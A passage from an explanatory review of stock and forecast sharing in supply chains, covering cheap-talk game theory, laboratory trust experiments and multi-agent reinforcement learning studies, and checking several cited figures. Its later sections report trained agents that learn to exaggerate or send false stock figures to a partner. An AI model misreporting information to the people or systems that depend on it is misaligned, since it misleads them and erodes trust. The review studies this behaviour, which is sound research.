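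The supplier must also know whether the shop would rather seem to have more stock than it does or less. A shop wants to look well stocked when it is haggling over a price, but short of stock when it is hoping for the last batch in a shortage. If the supplier doesn't know which of these matters more to the shop, it can't tell whether a shop that withholds its stock level has plenty of stock or none.

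### When it cannot

Now suppose the supplier cannot check the stock level a shop reports. All six shops would say 50, so the supplier would learn nothing and keep its guess of 25, whereas the same shops would reveal their true stock levels if it could check.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such cheap talk can still carry information if the sender wants the receiver to be only somewhat wrong. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) uses a version of that game with six evenly spaced states, which match the six stock levels here. The supplier wants its estimate to equal the true stock, while the shop wants the estimate to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the supplier's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

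With a bias of 12 units, shops will not report all six stock levels truthfully. A shop with 20 units wants the supplier to estimate 32, so it would rather claim 30. Shops will still report truthfully whether they are empty. If a shop reports "not empty", the supplier estimates 30 units, the average of the five levels above zero. An empty shop wants an estimate of 12. If it admits that it is empty, the estimate is 0, which is 12 too low. If it lies, the estimate is 30, which is 18 too high, so it tells the truth.

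If the bias is 5 units or less, every shop can report its exact level, because claiming the next level up would overshoot what the shop wants by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. If the bias is above 15 units, no message carries any information.

Another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, exists at every bias, including zero. The shop chooses its messages at random, so the supplier is right to ignore them, and because the supplier ignores them, the shop has no reason to choose them with care. Neither side can end this alone, even when both would gain from honest reports.

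### Sellers who say they are nearly sold out

Shops also make claims about their stock that customers can rarely check. *Buying from the Babbling Retailer?* (Allon and Bassamboo, 2011) models customers who can buy now at full price or wait for a sale, when the product may be gone. The retailer wants them to buy now. If the customers are all alike and there is only one retailer, its messages carry no information, because it would always send whichever message persuaded the most people to buy, regardless of its stock.

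A mix of customers gives the retailer some influence only under certain conditions. For example, the retailer has none if the customers who would pay more are also less willing to wait. Even when it can sway each group separately, its effective demand does not change. The retailer must be indifferent between its messages, or it would always send the better one. If "plenty left" leads 30 eager and 20 patient customers to buy now, "nearly gone" might lead 40 eager and 10 patient customers to buy now, but the total must be 50 either way.

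Allon, Bassamboo and Randhawa (2019) conclude in *Price as a Signal of Product Availability* that a firm can reveal availability through its prices when it cannot do so through words, although sometimes at a cost to the firm. A retailer loses money if it sets the wrong price for its stock, but it loses nothing by falsely saying that a product is "nearly gone".

Real shoppers do respond to notices of low stock. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* compares matched groups before and after a retailer began to disclose that a product was running low. Hourly sales rose by 13.6%, but return rates rose by 17.0%. This is consistent with the babbling result, which concerns a retailer that is free to say anything. A retailer whose website displays the actual count whenever stock is low is not free in that way. The returns also suggest that some shoppers were reacting to the pressure to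 hurry as much as to the information.

### A forecast that the supplier has to trust

The best evidence on unverifiable reports between firms concerns demand forecasts. A manufacturer knows more than its supplier about future demand, and the supplier has to build capacity before the orders arrive.

Suppose a manufacturer's forecast is equally likely to be 100 or 200 units, and demand is then equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 units of the forecast. The supplier spends $6 on each unit of capacity and sells each unit to the manufacturer for $8, and the manufacturer resells it for $12. The supplier should add a unit of capacity only if it has at least a 75% chance of selling that unit. If it knew the forecast, it would build capacity for 90 units when the forecast was 100 and for 190 when it was 200. The manufacturer always wants more capacity because it pays nothing for what goes unused.

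| | Capacity if forecast is 100 | Capacity if forecast is 200 | Supplier's average profit | Manufacturer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reports, believed | 90 | 190 | $270 | $555 |
| Reports ignored | 100 | 100 | $180 | $390 |
| Always "200", believed | 190 | 190 | $15 | $578 |

Both firms do better when reports are truthful and believed than when they are ignored. But a manufacturer that expects to sell 100 units gains $45 if the supplier believes a report of 200, and the lie costs the supplier $510. A supplier that foresees this will ignore the reports.

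In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) had people play a manufacturer and a supplier in a laboratory. The manufacturer privately received a forecast and could report anything to the supplier, and the supplier then chose its capacity. The participants cooperated even when they had no chance to build a reputation and no contract that rewarded honesty, although standard theory predicts that the report will be unrelated to the forecast and that the supplier will not use it.

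Özer and colleagues attribute this to trust and trustworthiness and argue that both come in degrees, whereas earlier models assumed that firms trust each other completely or not at all. Partial trust can change a decision a great deal. In the example, a supplier that thinks a report of 200 has a 60% chance of being true builds 105 units, while one that puts the chance at 90% builds about 187.

They also build a model in which people care about more than money, which is enough to explain honesty when the reward for lying is small. A manufacturer that would rather give up $45 than mislead its partner will report 100 truthfully, and a supplier that knows this can believe the report. The same manufacturer might lie for $400, so the result does not show that people will report honestly when the stakes are high, and the stakes in the laboratory are far lower than in a real factory. Choi, Özer and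 Zheng (2018), in *Network Trust and Trust Behaviors Among Executives in Supply Chain Interactions*, later ran a forecast-sharing experiment with executives who had 17 years of work experience on average, and combined it with a survey of their social networks.

### Backing a report with money

A manufacturer can make its forecast credible by offering contract terms that it would regret if the forecast were false. In *Contracting to Assure Supply*, Cachon and Lariviere (2001) study a manufacturer that gives its supplier a forecast and a contract. If the supplier accepts, it builds capacity. The manufacturer then receives a better forecast and places its final order.

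In the example, a manufacturer that expects to sell 200 units can offer a $50 fee along with its report. One that expects to sell 100 gains only $45 from the extra capacity, so it would lose $5 by making the same offer. The supplier can therefore believe any report that comes with the fee. Even though the manufacturer pays the fee half of the time, it earns $530 on average, compared with $390 when the supplier ignores its reports.

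A firm order works too, and may cost an honest manufacturer nothing. If the forecast is 200, demand never falls below 180, so a commitment to buy at least 170 units is harmless. A manufacturer that made the same commitment with a forecast of 100 would have about 70 unsold units and lose $160 on average, instead of earning $355.

Credibility also depends on how much freedom the supplier has to choose its capacity after it accepts the contract. Cachon and Lariviere distinguish forced compliance, which leaves the supplier little choice, from voluntary compliance, which leaves it a good deal. If a contract in the example called for 210 units, a supplier under voluntary compliance would still build 190, because the other 20 would cost more than they would earn. Cachon and Lariviere find contracts that make forecasts credible in both cases.

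A shop could back a stock report in the same way. If it sells 10 units a week and claims to have 40, it could promise not to order for three weeks. A shop with no stock that made this promise would lose three weeks of sales. The supplier can enforce the promise without counting the shop's stock, because it sees every order that the shop places.

### Programs that learn to send messages

A program that learns by trial and error has no conscience to stop it from lying, and its messages mean nothing at first. Condorelli and Furlan tested whether two such programs would develop a common language in the six-level game. The sender keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each message at each stock level, and the receiver keeps one for each of 11 responses to each message.

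After every round, each program moves the entry it just used a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. If the entry was −0.040 and the payoff was −0.010, the new entry is −0.037. The programs mostly choose the action with the best entry, and try others less often as the rounds go by. They play up to ten million rounds but don't remember past ones, so the receiver cannot punish a liar and the sender cannot build a reputation.

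Condorelli and Furlan ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias, ranging from 0 to 25 in the units of the stock example. The programs settled down in every run, usually at or very near an equilibrium. They exchanged a substantial amount of information at biases of up to 15 units, where an informative equilibrium existed, and less of it as the bias grew.

For biases between 5 and 15 units, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. Below 5 units, where complete honesty is an equilibrium, they were completely honest only when the bias was close to zero. People tend to reveal more than theory predicts. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports that senders in a laboratory version of the game revealed more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, and participants in the forecast experiment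 shared information where theory predicted none.

The result held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of stock levels, the number of messages and the form of the payoffs. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored every message, while the sender ended up better off. They have no convincing explanation for this, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good responses to the same message.

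### Why babbling does not last

A program learns which messages to send only from differences in the payoffs they earn. If the receiver responds to every message in the same way, all six messages earn the same payoff at any given stock level. The sender's entries for them then drift towards the same number, and it ends up choosing messages at random. A receiver that gets random messages learns to estimate 25 whatever the message. Neither program then gets feedback that would lead it to change.

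Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, show how a receiver that pays attention can break this deadlock. Suppose a babbling sender, by chance, starts sending message A twice as often as before when the shop has 50 units. A receiver that notices raises its stock estimate after A from 25 to about 28.6 units. Fully stocked shops now earn more by sending A, and empty ones earn more by avoiding it. The sender's table records both facts, A becomes a more reliable sign of high stock, and the receiver raises its estimate again.

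In Calvano and colleagues' model, only the sender is a learning program. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally to it, as a person might after using a recommendation system long enough to know how it behaves. They prove that when the two have the same interests, any language the sender settles on must be highly informative. In 1,000 simulations with 21 states, all starting from babbling (messages that carry no information), the messages delivered between 98.0% and 99.5% of the benefit of full information.

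The messages never conveyed all of the sender's information, because the sender keeps experimenting. Any message might be an experiment, so the receiver moves its estimate a little towards the average. The sender makes up for this by exaggerating, so the highest few states end up sharing one message and the lowest few another.

When the sender wants higher estimates than the receiver does, the sender never settles on fixed meanings for its messages. In simulations with a bias of 10% or 20% of the whole range, senders in the highest states all sent the same message. Senders in each lower state switched to the message of a state above it, and the receiver kept lowering its estimates to match. The message that had marked the lowest state fell out of use, so the receiver came to treat it as uninformative. Senders in the middle states then picked it up, and the cycle continued. Even so, both sides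 earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game, because the receiver could nearly always tell the states below the top group apart.

Condorelli and Furlan's programs settled at similar levels of bias. Two differences between the models probably explain this. Their programs gradually stop experimenting, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sender never quite does, and their receiver has to learn by trial and error. With two learners, each one's payoffs change as the other changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the usual justification for training an agent as if its partners were part of its environment holds only while those partners do not change. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that learned more slowly than the sender could return communication to babbling, but they have not tested this.

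Learning may be slow in a supply chain. In the signalling games, the receiver responds at once and the payoff depends only on the state and the response. When a factory tells a retailer about its stock, the retailer's next order may not affect the factory's costs for weeks, and by then customer demand and the factory's own decisions have affected them too. A factory agent that can choose between truth, lies and silence may therefore never learn that one kind of message leads to slightly lower costs than another.

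A common vocabulary makes the problem easier. Calvano and colleagues also tried versions in which each state had a natural message, and either some receivers took messages at face value or the sender's payoff was slightly lower when it used a different one. The sender learned to use the natural messages. Language models that send each other forecasts already have such a vocabulary, since "we have 40 units" means the same to both from the start, but the sender can still misreport the number.

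## Trained agents that work for a common goal

The two programs in the signalling games had partly conflicting interests. If a designer instead rewards every agent in a chain for the chain's total result, no agent gains anything from a false stock report. Sharing is then useful only if it helps the agents order better. They can share data while they train, while they run the chain, or both.

### One trained player in the beer game

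*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier learning programs that used stock information from every stage to place orders. To keep the number of situations manageable, these programs sorted each stage's inventory position into nine or ten ranges. Even with nine ranges, four stages have 6,561 possible combinations.

Their own agent, described in a 2022 journal article, plays by the normal rules and sees only its own stage. It uses the last five or ten weeks of data on its stock, backorders, goods on order, incoming orders and deliveries to decide how much more or less to order than its customer just did. A neural network estimates the long-run cost of each choice, and the agent picks the one with the lowest estimate. Early in training it mostly orders at random to learn the effects of different orders. Training lasts up to 60,000 games.

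An agent that counted only its own costs could hurt the team. In one version of the game, every stage pays for stock but only the retailer pays for stockouts, so a selfish factory would order nothing. To prevent this, after each training game the researchers take the average weekly cost of the other stages, multiply it by a weight, and add the result to the agent's cost for every week of that game. If each of the other stages cost $4 a week and the weight is 10, the agent's cost rises by $40 every week. The agent stays selfish if the weight is too small and neglects its own costs if the weight is too large. It receives no other information from its partners, and it receives this only in training.

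The researchers put the agent in each of the four positions in turn, with customers buying 0, 1 or 2 cases a week. When its partners followed the best base-stock policy, the chain's costs were 2.3% higher on average than with four base-stock players. The agent helped more when its partners ordered by Sterman's formula for human behaviour. The table shows the chain's average cost when three stages followed that formula and either a base-stock player or the trained agent took the fourth. When all four stages followed the formula, the cost was 45.13.

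| Position | Base-stock player | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 |
| Wholesaler | 33.27 | 25.72 |
| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 |
| Factory | 31.52 | 6.64 |

The agent lowered costs at its own stage and at the stages between it and the customer, but hardly at all upstream. With the agent as distributor, the factory's cost was still 12.53. This is probably because the agent held back goods that its partners had ordered in excess. In this version, it pays nothing for backorders unless it is the retailer, so it can keep everyone's stock low at no cost to itself.

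In harder versions of the game, the agent's costs were about a third lower than a base-stock player's when the partners followed Sterman's formula. When the partners ordered at random, the agent's costs were 8% lower on average, but 6% higher in the version with Croson and Donohue's demand of 0 to 8 cases.

These partners were formulas rather than people, and the researchers did not test an agent that could see everyone's stock, so the study cannot show how much sharing stock information would help. It does show that an agent can manage without stock data if it has learned how its partners order. The agent needs more training when its partners or costs change. Finding and training the original networks took about 329 days of processor time. Adapting a trained network to a new position or new costs was about 17 times faster, but the results were somewhat worse.

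### Central training with local execution

Later studies train an agent for every stage at once, so each agent again has to learn while its partners are changing. Central training with local execution is a common remedy, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) notes that multi-agent inventory studies still often use it.

Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems*, give each agent two neural networks. One is its policy, which places the orders. The other, called the critic, helps to train the policy. Training repeats these steps:

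1. Each policy places an order in a simulated chain, using only its own stage's data.
2. Every agent receives the same reward, the average profit of all the stages.
3. Each agent's critic, which sees every stage's data and orders, estimates how much profit to expect.
4. If the chain does better than the critic expected, training makes the policy's order more likely in similar situations. If it does worse, training makes the order less likely.

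When training ends, the designer discards the critics and gives each stage only its policy, which needs no data from anyone else.

Suppose a retailer orders its usual 10 units and the chain's profit collapses because the factory has run out of stock. A critic given only the retailer's data would have predicted normal profit, so training would wrongly discourage the order for 10. If the critic also had the factory's stock level, it would have predicted the low profit, and training would not discourage the order.

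Mousa and colleagues compared this method with independent agents, whose critics use data only from their own stage, and with one trained controller that uses all the data to place every order. They also calculated the best possible result if future demand were known, a benchmark no real controller could reach. Customer demand was random, averaging 5 units a period in the four-stage chain. In the branching chain, one site supplied more than one customer.

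| Controller | Reward, four-stage chain | Reward, branching chain |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows future demand | 619.4 | 926.3 |
| One trained controller with all the data | 477.1 | 716.1 |
| Separate agents, data shared in training | 463.0 | 651.2 |
| Separate agents, no data shared | 443.8 | 642.3 |
| Conventional planning method | 416.8 | 754.3 |

Agents that shared data only in training fell 3% short of the fully informed controller in the four-stage chain and 9% short in the branching one. Independent agents fell 7% and 10% short. The fully informed controller also held the least stock of all the trained systems in both chains. In the four-stage chain it held 42% less than the independent agents, which presumably kept more stock to guard against what they could not see.

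These gaps are only a rough guide to the value of sharing stock data in real time. The informed controller also places everyone's orders, so part of its advantage may come from central decisions. It was also not the best possible controller. In the branching chain, it performed worse than the conventional method, in which the stages coordinate their calculations as they go. In an eight-stage chain, it performed worse than the agents that had shared data only in training. Extra data gives a learning program more to process, and the researchers had tuned all their programs on the four-stage chain.

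Live data seemed to matter more when demand changed unexpectedly. Mousa and colleagues trained agents on steady demand, then tested them on demand that sometimes doubled or fell to zero. The separate agents' results dropped further than the informed controller's. They explain that without communication, information moves up the chain only as fast as the orders do, so the upstream stages react too late. Separate agents trained on such swings came close to the informed controller when the swings were frequent.

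The common reward also mattered. When each agent received only its own stage's profit, training became unstable and the chain earned much less. This change had the least effect on agents that all used one network, but in the branching chain with a common reward, one network for every site did much worse than separate networks. A factory and a retailer could also use one policy or two, and their jobs differ more.

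### Adding a map of the chain

Two members of the same team, Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2024), tried the method on larger chains in *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control*. They simulated networks of 6, 12, 18 and 24 sites. Each agent set the stock level at which to reorder and the level to order up to every period.

Here, sharing everyone's data in training did worse than sharing nothing, and the gap grew with the number of agents. The critic's input grows with the chain. If each site supplies five figures, a critic for 24 sites must learn from 120, most of them from sites that barely affect one another. All the agents also learn from the same estimate, so it is hard to tell whose order helped.

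The researchers therefore gave the critic a map of which sites supply which. A graph neural network, designed for data about linked items, repeatedly combines each site's figures with those of its direct neighbours. In a simplified version, a site with 20 units whose two neighbours have 50 and 80 would have the average of all three, 50, after the first round. After three rounds, each site's figures reflect sites up to three links away. The program then averages the results over all sites, so the critic's input stays the same size however many sites there are.

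With the averaging step, the graph network beat both the independent agents and the agents with plain data sharing in all four networks. Without it, the graph network did not always beat the simpler methods. Adding random noise to the critic's estimates, which keeps the policies from fitting chance patterns in the training runs, helped further with 24 agents but not with six.

Kotecha and del Rio Chanona describe the graph network as a way for agents to communicate, but it feeds only the critic, so no site receives its neighbours' stock figures once training ends. The improvement also looks modest, since a much simpler rule with fixed reorder levels earned about as much as their best method. That rule uses no shared data once the levels are set, but its profits varied more from run to run.

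### Training without pooling the data

Central training still requires someone to assemble every stage's data or build a simulator with each stage's costs and delays. Firms that want to keep their stock private may object to that as much as to a live data feed. In federated training, each firm trains a model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which combines them and returns an improved model. *PA-CFL* (2025), a paper on retail sales forecasting, cites work in which federated training improved demand forecasts and reduced the bullwhip effect without exchanging raw data. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error and share only their networks' outputs.

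*Leveraging Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Digital Transformation in Supply Chain Inventory Optimization* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to stock. Each firm's network condenses the firm's last five days of data and its latest order into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the firms exchange these embeddings and a measure of how wrong their critics' estimates were. Each critic focuses on the firm's direct suppliers and customers. After training, each firm decides its orders using only its own data.

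The researchers simulated the beer game and three networks of 17, 22 and 27 sites, whose layouts came from real supply chains. In the more complicated networks, two conventional methods led to costs 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as those of the trained agents. In the simple ones, the better of the two methods did about as well as the agents.

They also trained a version whose agents could see everyone's data while running the chain. This is a cleaner test of live sharing than Mousa and colleagues' comparison, because each agent places its own orders in both versions. Costs in the two versions were about the same in every network and at every delivery time, so live stock data added almost nothing for these agents, which had trained together. The classic models would also predict a small gain, because average demand was constant and the firms did not have to order in batches.

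Sharing information may steady orders even where it hardly lowers costs. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues that concluded information sharing among trained agents helps reduce the bullwhip effect.

The method's privacy is less certain than its performance. Zhang and colleagues concede that some raw data might be recoverable from the embeddings, but their experiments measured costs and training time and did not test this. Their method also has each agent sample orders from the other agents' current policies, so the firms have to give some access to those policies. A supplier with a copy of its customer's policy could estimate the customer's stock from the customer's orders, much as it can when it knows the customer's base-stock target.

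This method does not use federated training, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Other research has combined federated training with multi-agent learning in a simulated aerospace supply chain and reported profits comparable to those with full visibility. Federated training still carries some risk, because changes in a model can reveal something about the data behind them.

### Paying for each message

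Live sharing should be worth more when demand shifts in ways that one stage notices before another. Sudhakara and Zhang study this case with two retailers that minimise their joint costs. The market is either weak, with average weekly sales of 5 units at each retailer, or strong, with an average of 15. Each week it has an 80% chance of staying in the same state, which neither retailer can observe directly. A leftover unit costs 1, a lost sale 5 and a message 2. After placing their orders, the retailers decide whether to report their demand, and possibly their stock.

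The problem is hard to solve directly because each retailer has to allow for what the other knows. The common-information method replaces the two retailers with an imaginary coordinator that knows only what both of them know. From past messages, the coordinator works out how likely each market state and stock level is. It then issues rules, such as "bring your stock up to 12, and report if you sell more than 10", which each retailer applies to its private figures. If a retailer sends no report under this rule, the other can infer that it sold 10 or fewer. Both retailers can do the coordinator's calculations themselves because these use only common knowledge.

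Suppose both retailers think there is a 10% chance that the market is strong, and retailer A then sells 12 units. Sales of 12 are about 24 times as likely in a strong market as in a weak one, so the chance of a strong market rises to about 73%. If A reports its sales, retailer B should expect to sell 11.4 units the following week instead of 7.6, before taking its own sales into account. In one simulation, a report like this led the second retailer to order more and avoid running out.

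The table gives average weekly costs, except for sharing every three weeks, for which Sudhakara and Zhang report only the total cost. Under the threshold rule, an agent sends a message whenever sales exceed 10.

| Policy | Leftover stock | Lost sales | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never share | 12.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| Share every three weeks | | | | about 14.0 |
| Threshold rule | 8.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 13.1 |
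| Coordinator's policy | 8.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Always share | 7.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

Always sharing is the cheapest policy in these figures, although Sudhakara and Zhang conclude otherwise. Their message costs also don't match their message counts. They report that the retailers communicated 23 times in 100 weeks under the coordinator's policy and 100 times under constant sharing. If communicating every week costs 2.0 a week, the coordinator's policy should have a message cost of about 0.5 a week, not 1.2. Its total cost would then be about 12.1, making it the cheapest policy. If 1.2 is right, the retailers communicated far more often than reported, and constant sharing was cheaper.

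The saving over never sharing is about 30% either way, but the retailers that never share use a short-sighted ordering rule, and a better one would probably close part of the gap. The effect of the message price is easier to trust. When messages were free, the best policy was to share every week, and when they cost more than 5, the retailers almost stopped sharing. With three retailers, a report from one was often enough to trigger a round of messages, though the policy sometimes required two high sales figures.

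A planning program computes these retailers' policy in advance, whereas the trained agents learn by trial and error. The program needs the costs and the probabilities of demand. It also takes shortcuts, such as considering only policies that set stock targets, so its "optimal" policy is an approximation and can perform worse than constant sharing. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of retailers. If each holds up to 20 units of stock, there are about 18,500 situations for three retailers and more than 30 trillion for ten.

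For larger groups, Sudhakara and Zhang suggest simple rules, such as sharing sales data only when sales are outside the usual range. These rules work only if every retailer follows them. If a retailer with unusually high sales withholds its data, the others will assume its sales were normal and be more misled than if they had never agreed on a rule.

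## A trained factory that can tell the truth, lie or stay silent

Separate firms would be more likely to train their agents on their own profits than on a common goal. A team from Wuhan University of Technology and the University of Southampton studied this situation in a chain with one factory and one retailer. The team first trained the two agents without any messages, then let the factory agent report its stock truthfully, make up a figure or report nothing.

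### One policy for both firms, or one each

*Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025) compares two ways of running the chain. In one, a single policy uses both firms' stock information to make both firms' decisions. In the other, each firm has its own policy, which receives only that firm's stock, stockouts, overstock and last three days of demand, plus a price. The researchers consider separate policies more realistic because few firms trust each other enough to share everything.

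The factory buys from an outside source that never runs out and sells to the retailer, which sells to customers. Every day, each firm orders 0 to 20 units and sets a price of 0 to 6 per unit. A game lasts 30 days.

| | Retailer | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Storage capacity | 20 | 60 |
| Cost of buying a unit | the factory's price | 0.2 |
| Cost of holding a unit for a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
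| Overstock penalty per unit above capacity | 1 | 1 |
| Stockout cost per missing unit | 140 | 70 |

Demand averages 10 units a day in the high-demand setting and 2 in the low-demand one. Running out costs the retailer far more than anything else, at 140 per missing unit, while selling a unit brings in at most 6. By the formula for the best base-stock target, the retailer should stock enough to meet a day's demand with a probability of 140/140.2, or 99.86%. That takes about 5 units when demand is low. When demand is high, it takes about 20, which is all the retailer can store without a penalty, so the retailer has almost no choice about its stock.

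The team trained the agents under two reward rules. Under the own-profit rule, each agent's reward is its firm's profit. Under the partner-penalty rule, the retailer also loses 70 for each unit by which its order exceeds the factory's stock, and the factory also loses 140 for each unit that the retailer's customers want and can't get. This resembles the shared stockout costs in Cachon and Zipkin's model, except that the firms don't pay each other. Both agents' rewards fall for the same stockout, so the sum of their rewards counts it twice.

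The table gives the average reward per game over five training runs. The learning method is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*.

| Demand and reward rule | One policy, total | Separate policies, factory | Separate policies, retailer | Separate policies, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, own profit | 2,406 | 1,497 | 394 | 1,891 |
| High, partner penalty | 2,405 | 1,446 | 376 | 1,821 |
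| Low, own profit | 2,385 | 93 | 131 | 224 |
| Low, partner penalty | 2,392 | 30 | 127 | 156 |

The single policy earned 27% more than the separate ones under high demand and more than ten times as much under low demand. The low-demand figure can't be a real profit if the game works as described, so it isn't reliable evidence for sharing everything. Customers who buy 2 units a day for 30 days at a price of 6 or less pay at most 360, but the single policy earned 2,385. It earned about the same under high demand, when customers bought five times as much.

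Wang and colleagues attribute the single policy's success mainly to higher prices. But they compare the factory's prices, which their printed equations count as income for the factory and a cost for the retailer, so these prices cancel out of the total. Either the games were much longer than 30 days or the program's accounting differs from the equations. With another learning method, proximal policy optimisation, the single policy earned 1,271 under high demand, while separate policies earned 1,754. The gap between one policy and two is therefore a poor measure of the value of shared information.

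With separate policies, the factory made almost four times as much as the retailer under high demand, but less than the retailer under low demand. The partner penalty lowered the total slightly in both settings, which the double counting alone could cause. Wang and colleagues suggested that the agents might cooperate better if they could observe more of each other's situation.

### Four rules for the factory's messages

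In 2026, the same team kept the separate policies, the two levels of demand and the two reward rules, and let the factory agent send the retailer a figure for its stock. Under the four message rules, the factory always stayed silent, always told the truth, always lied by sending a random number, or chose among the three for itself. The team simulated each of the 16 combinations of demand level, reward rule and message rule ten times.

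Under low demand, the eight combinations gave these average rewards:

| Reward rule | Factory's message | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | Silence | 42.6 | −94.7 | −52.0 |
| Own profit | Truth | 71.8 | −190.8 | −118.9 |
| Own profit | Lie | −5.9 | −139.2 | −145.0 |
| Own profit | Free choice | 46.3 | −174.4 | −128.0 |
| Partner penalty | Silence | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
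| Partner penalty | Truth | 109.9 | −87.5 | 22.3 |
| Partner penalty | Lie | −9.6 | −135.2 | −144.8 |
| Partner penalty | Free choice | 33.7 | −89.0 | −55.3 |

Under high demand, messages mattered much less, changing rewards by between −9.5% and +0.9%. The best message was the lie, which raised the factory's reward by 0.9%, lowered the retailer's by 0.7% and slightly increased the total. When the factory chose for itself, the total was 1,311 under the own-profit rule and 1,288 under the partner penalty. The team attributes the small differences to the large stock that high demand requires, which fits the calculation that the retailer needs all of its storage.

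### What the retailer did with the truth

The retailer kept less stock whenever the factory sent it anything. The table shows the average stock of each firm under low demand.

| Factory's message | Retailer, own profit | Retailer, partner penalty | Factory, own profit | Factory, partner penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9 | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| Truth | 5.5 | 5 | 21 | 15 |
| Lie | 7.3 | 4 | 23 | 17 |
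| Free choice | 7.5 | 4 | 19 | 14 |

Under the own-profit rule, a retailer that received true figures held 5.5 units instead of 9 and ran out three times as often. The study gives the stockout rates as 0.024% and 0.008%, but these are probably fractions of days that should read 2.4% and 0.8%, because 0.024% of the 300 days in ten games is less than a tenth of a day. At those higher rates, the extra stockouts would cost the retailer about 67 per game if it was one unit short each time. Lower holding costs would save it 21, leaving a net loss of about 46. Its reward fell by 96, so it must also have had larger shortages or paid the factory more.

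A retailer that can see the factory is well stocked has some reason to hold less stock itself, but here the saving is tiny compared with the cost of a stockout. The best target is about 5 units, so an average of 5.5 would have been enough if the retailer had kept its stock steady. In the 2025 study, however, the low-demand retailer filled its storage and let the stock run down to zero before ordering again. If it still ordered this way, a lower average would mean more days close to zero.

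Under the partner penalty, a retailer that was told the truth held 5 units instead of 6, and the factory held 15 instead of 18 and never ran out. The team expected this, because the penalty charges the retailer for ordering more than the factory has.

### Where the reported gains come from

The team concludes that truth is the best policy under low demand and reports that it raised the factory's reward by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. These percentages compare a silent factory under the own-profit rule with an honest one under the partner penalty. The reward rule and the message therefore change at the same time. The rewards in the first table allow each change to be counted separately:

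| Change | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the partner penalty, with the factory still silent | −38.0 | +98.0 | +60.0 |
| Then have the factory tell the truth | +105.2 | −90.9 | +14.3 |
| Both changes together | +67.2 | +7.1 | +74.4 |

The retailer gained a lot from the penalty but lost most of that gain when the factory told the truth. The penalty produced about four-fifths of the improvement in the total without any message. If the factory starts telling the truth under the own-profit rule, the factory gains 29, the retailer loses 96 and the total falls from −52 to −119. Truth therefore helped the factory and hurt the retailer under both rules, and it raised the total only under the partner penalty.

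The percentages also compare two different scores, because rewards under the partner penalty include a deduction for the other firm's stockouts. The silent factory's reward fell by 38 when the team introduced the penalty. If the retailer was one unit short on 0.9% of days, the deduction would be 0.009 × 30 × 140, or about 38, so the factory's own profit may not have changed.

Under the partner penalty, most of the honest factory's gain matches the retailer's loss. One likely cause is the price the factory charges the retailer, since raising it moves money from the retailer to the factory without changing their combined total. The two firms trade roughly 60 units in a low-demand game, so a price rise of about 1.50 per unit would move 90. Prices in the 2025 study varied enough for this. Under low demand, the separately trained factory charged 3.08 on average, with some prices above 5 and others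 below 1.

### Whether the factory's stock matters to the retailer

A retailer should care about its supplier's stock if a supplier that runs out delivers late or not at all. The 2025 study prints one rule for both firms' stock:

stock tomorrow = stock today + units ordered − units demanded

This rule doesn't limit the retailer's delivery to what the factory has. If the factory has 6 units and the retailer orders 9, the retailer receives all 9 and the factory pays 3 × 70 = 210 for the shortage. If the 2026 program works the same way, an empty factory costs the retailer nothing under the own-profit rule. Knowing the factory's stock could then help the retailer only indirectly, for example by helping it predict the factory's next price. However, the team assumes in its discussion that even a selfish retailer needs the factory to have enough stock when it orders.

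Under the partner penalty, the factory's stock directly affects the retailer, which also loses 210 in the example. The retailer would do better to order 6 units and wait a day for the rest, provided its own stock can cover the day's sales. With true stock figures, it can judge when to do this. A retailer that used the figures well should have earned at least as much as one that received none, because it could ignore them. Its reward fell by 91 instead, so either it used them badly or the factory changed its behaviour, perhaps by charging more.

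The penalty also reveals some of the factory's stock figures during training. A retailer that orders 9 units and loses 210 for the factory's shortage could work out that the factory had 6. This deduction is not an input to the retailer's policy when it places an order, but training adjusts the policy in response to it. A retailer supplied by a silent factory therefore learns roughly how much it can order, much as centrally trained agents do.

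Deliveries take no time in this chain, as the team points out. In the classic models, knowing a supplier's stock is useful because it warns the retailer of a delay weeks ahead. Here the retailer has no delay to prepare for and, under the rule as printed, no shortfall either. Even in Croson and Donohue's beer game, where late deliveries were common, showing players the stock upstream of them did little for the retailers. The team proposes studying longer chains and several competing suppliers next. Either would help to show whether stock reports matter, but only if the program also makes the retailer wait when the factory runs short.

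### Random numbers and chance

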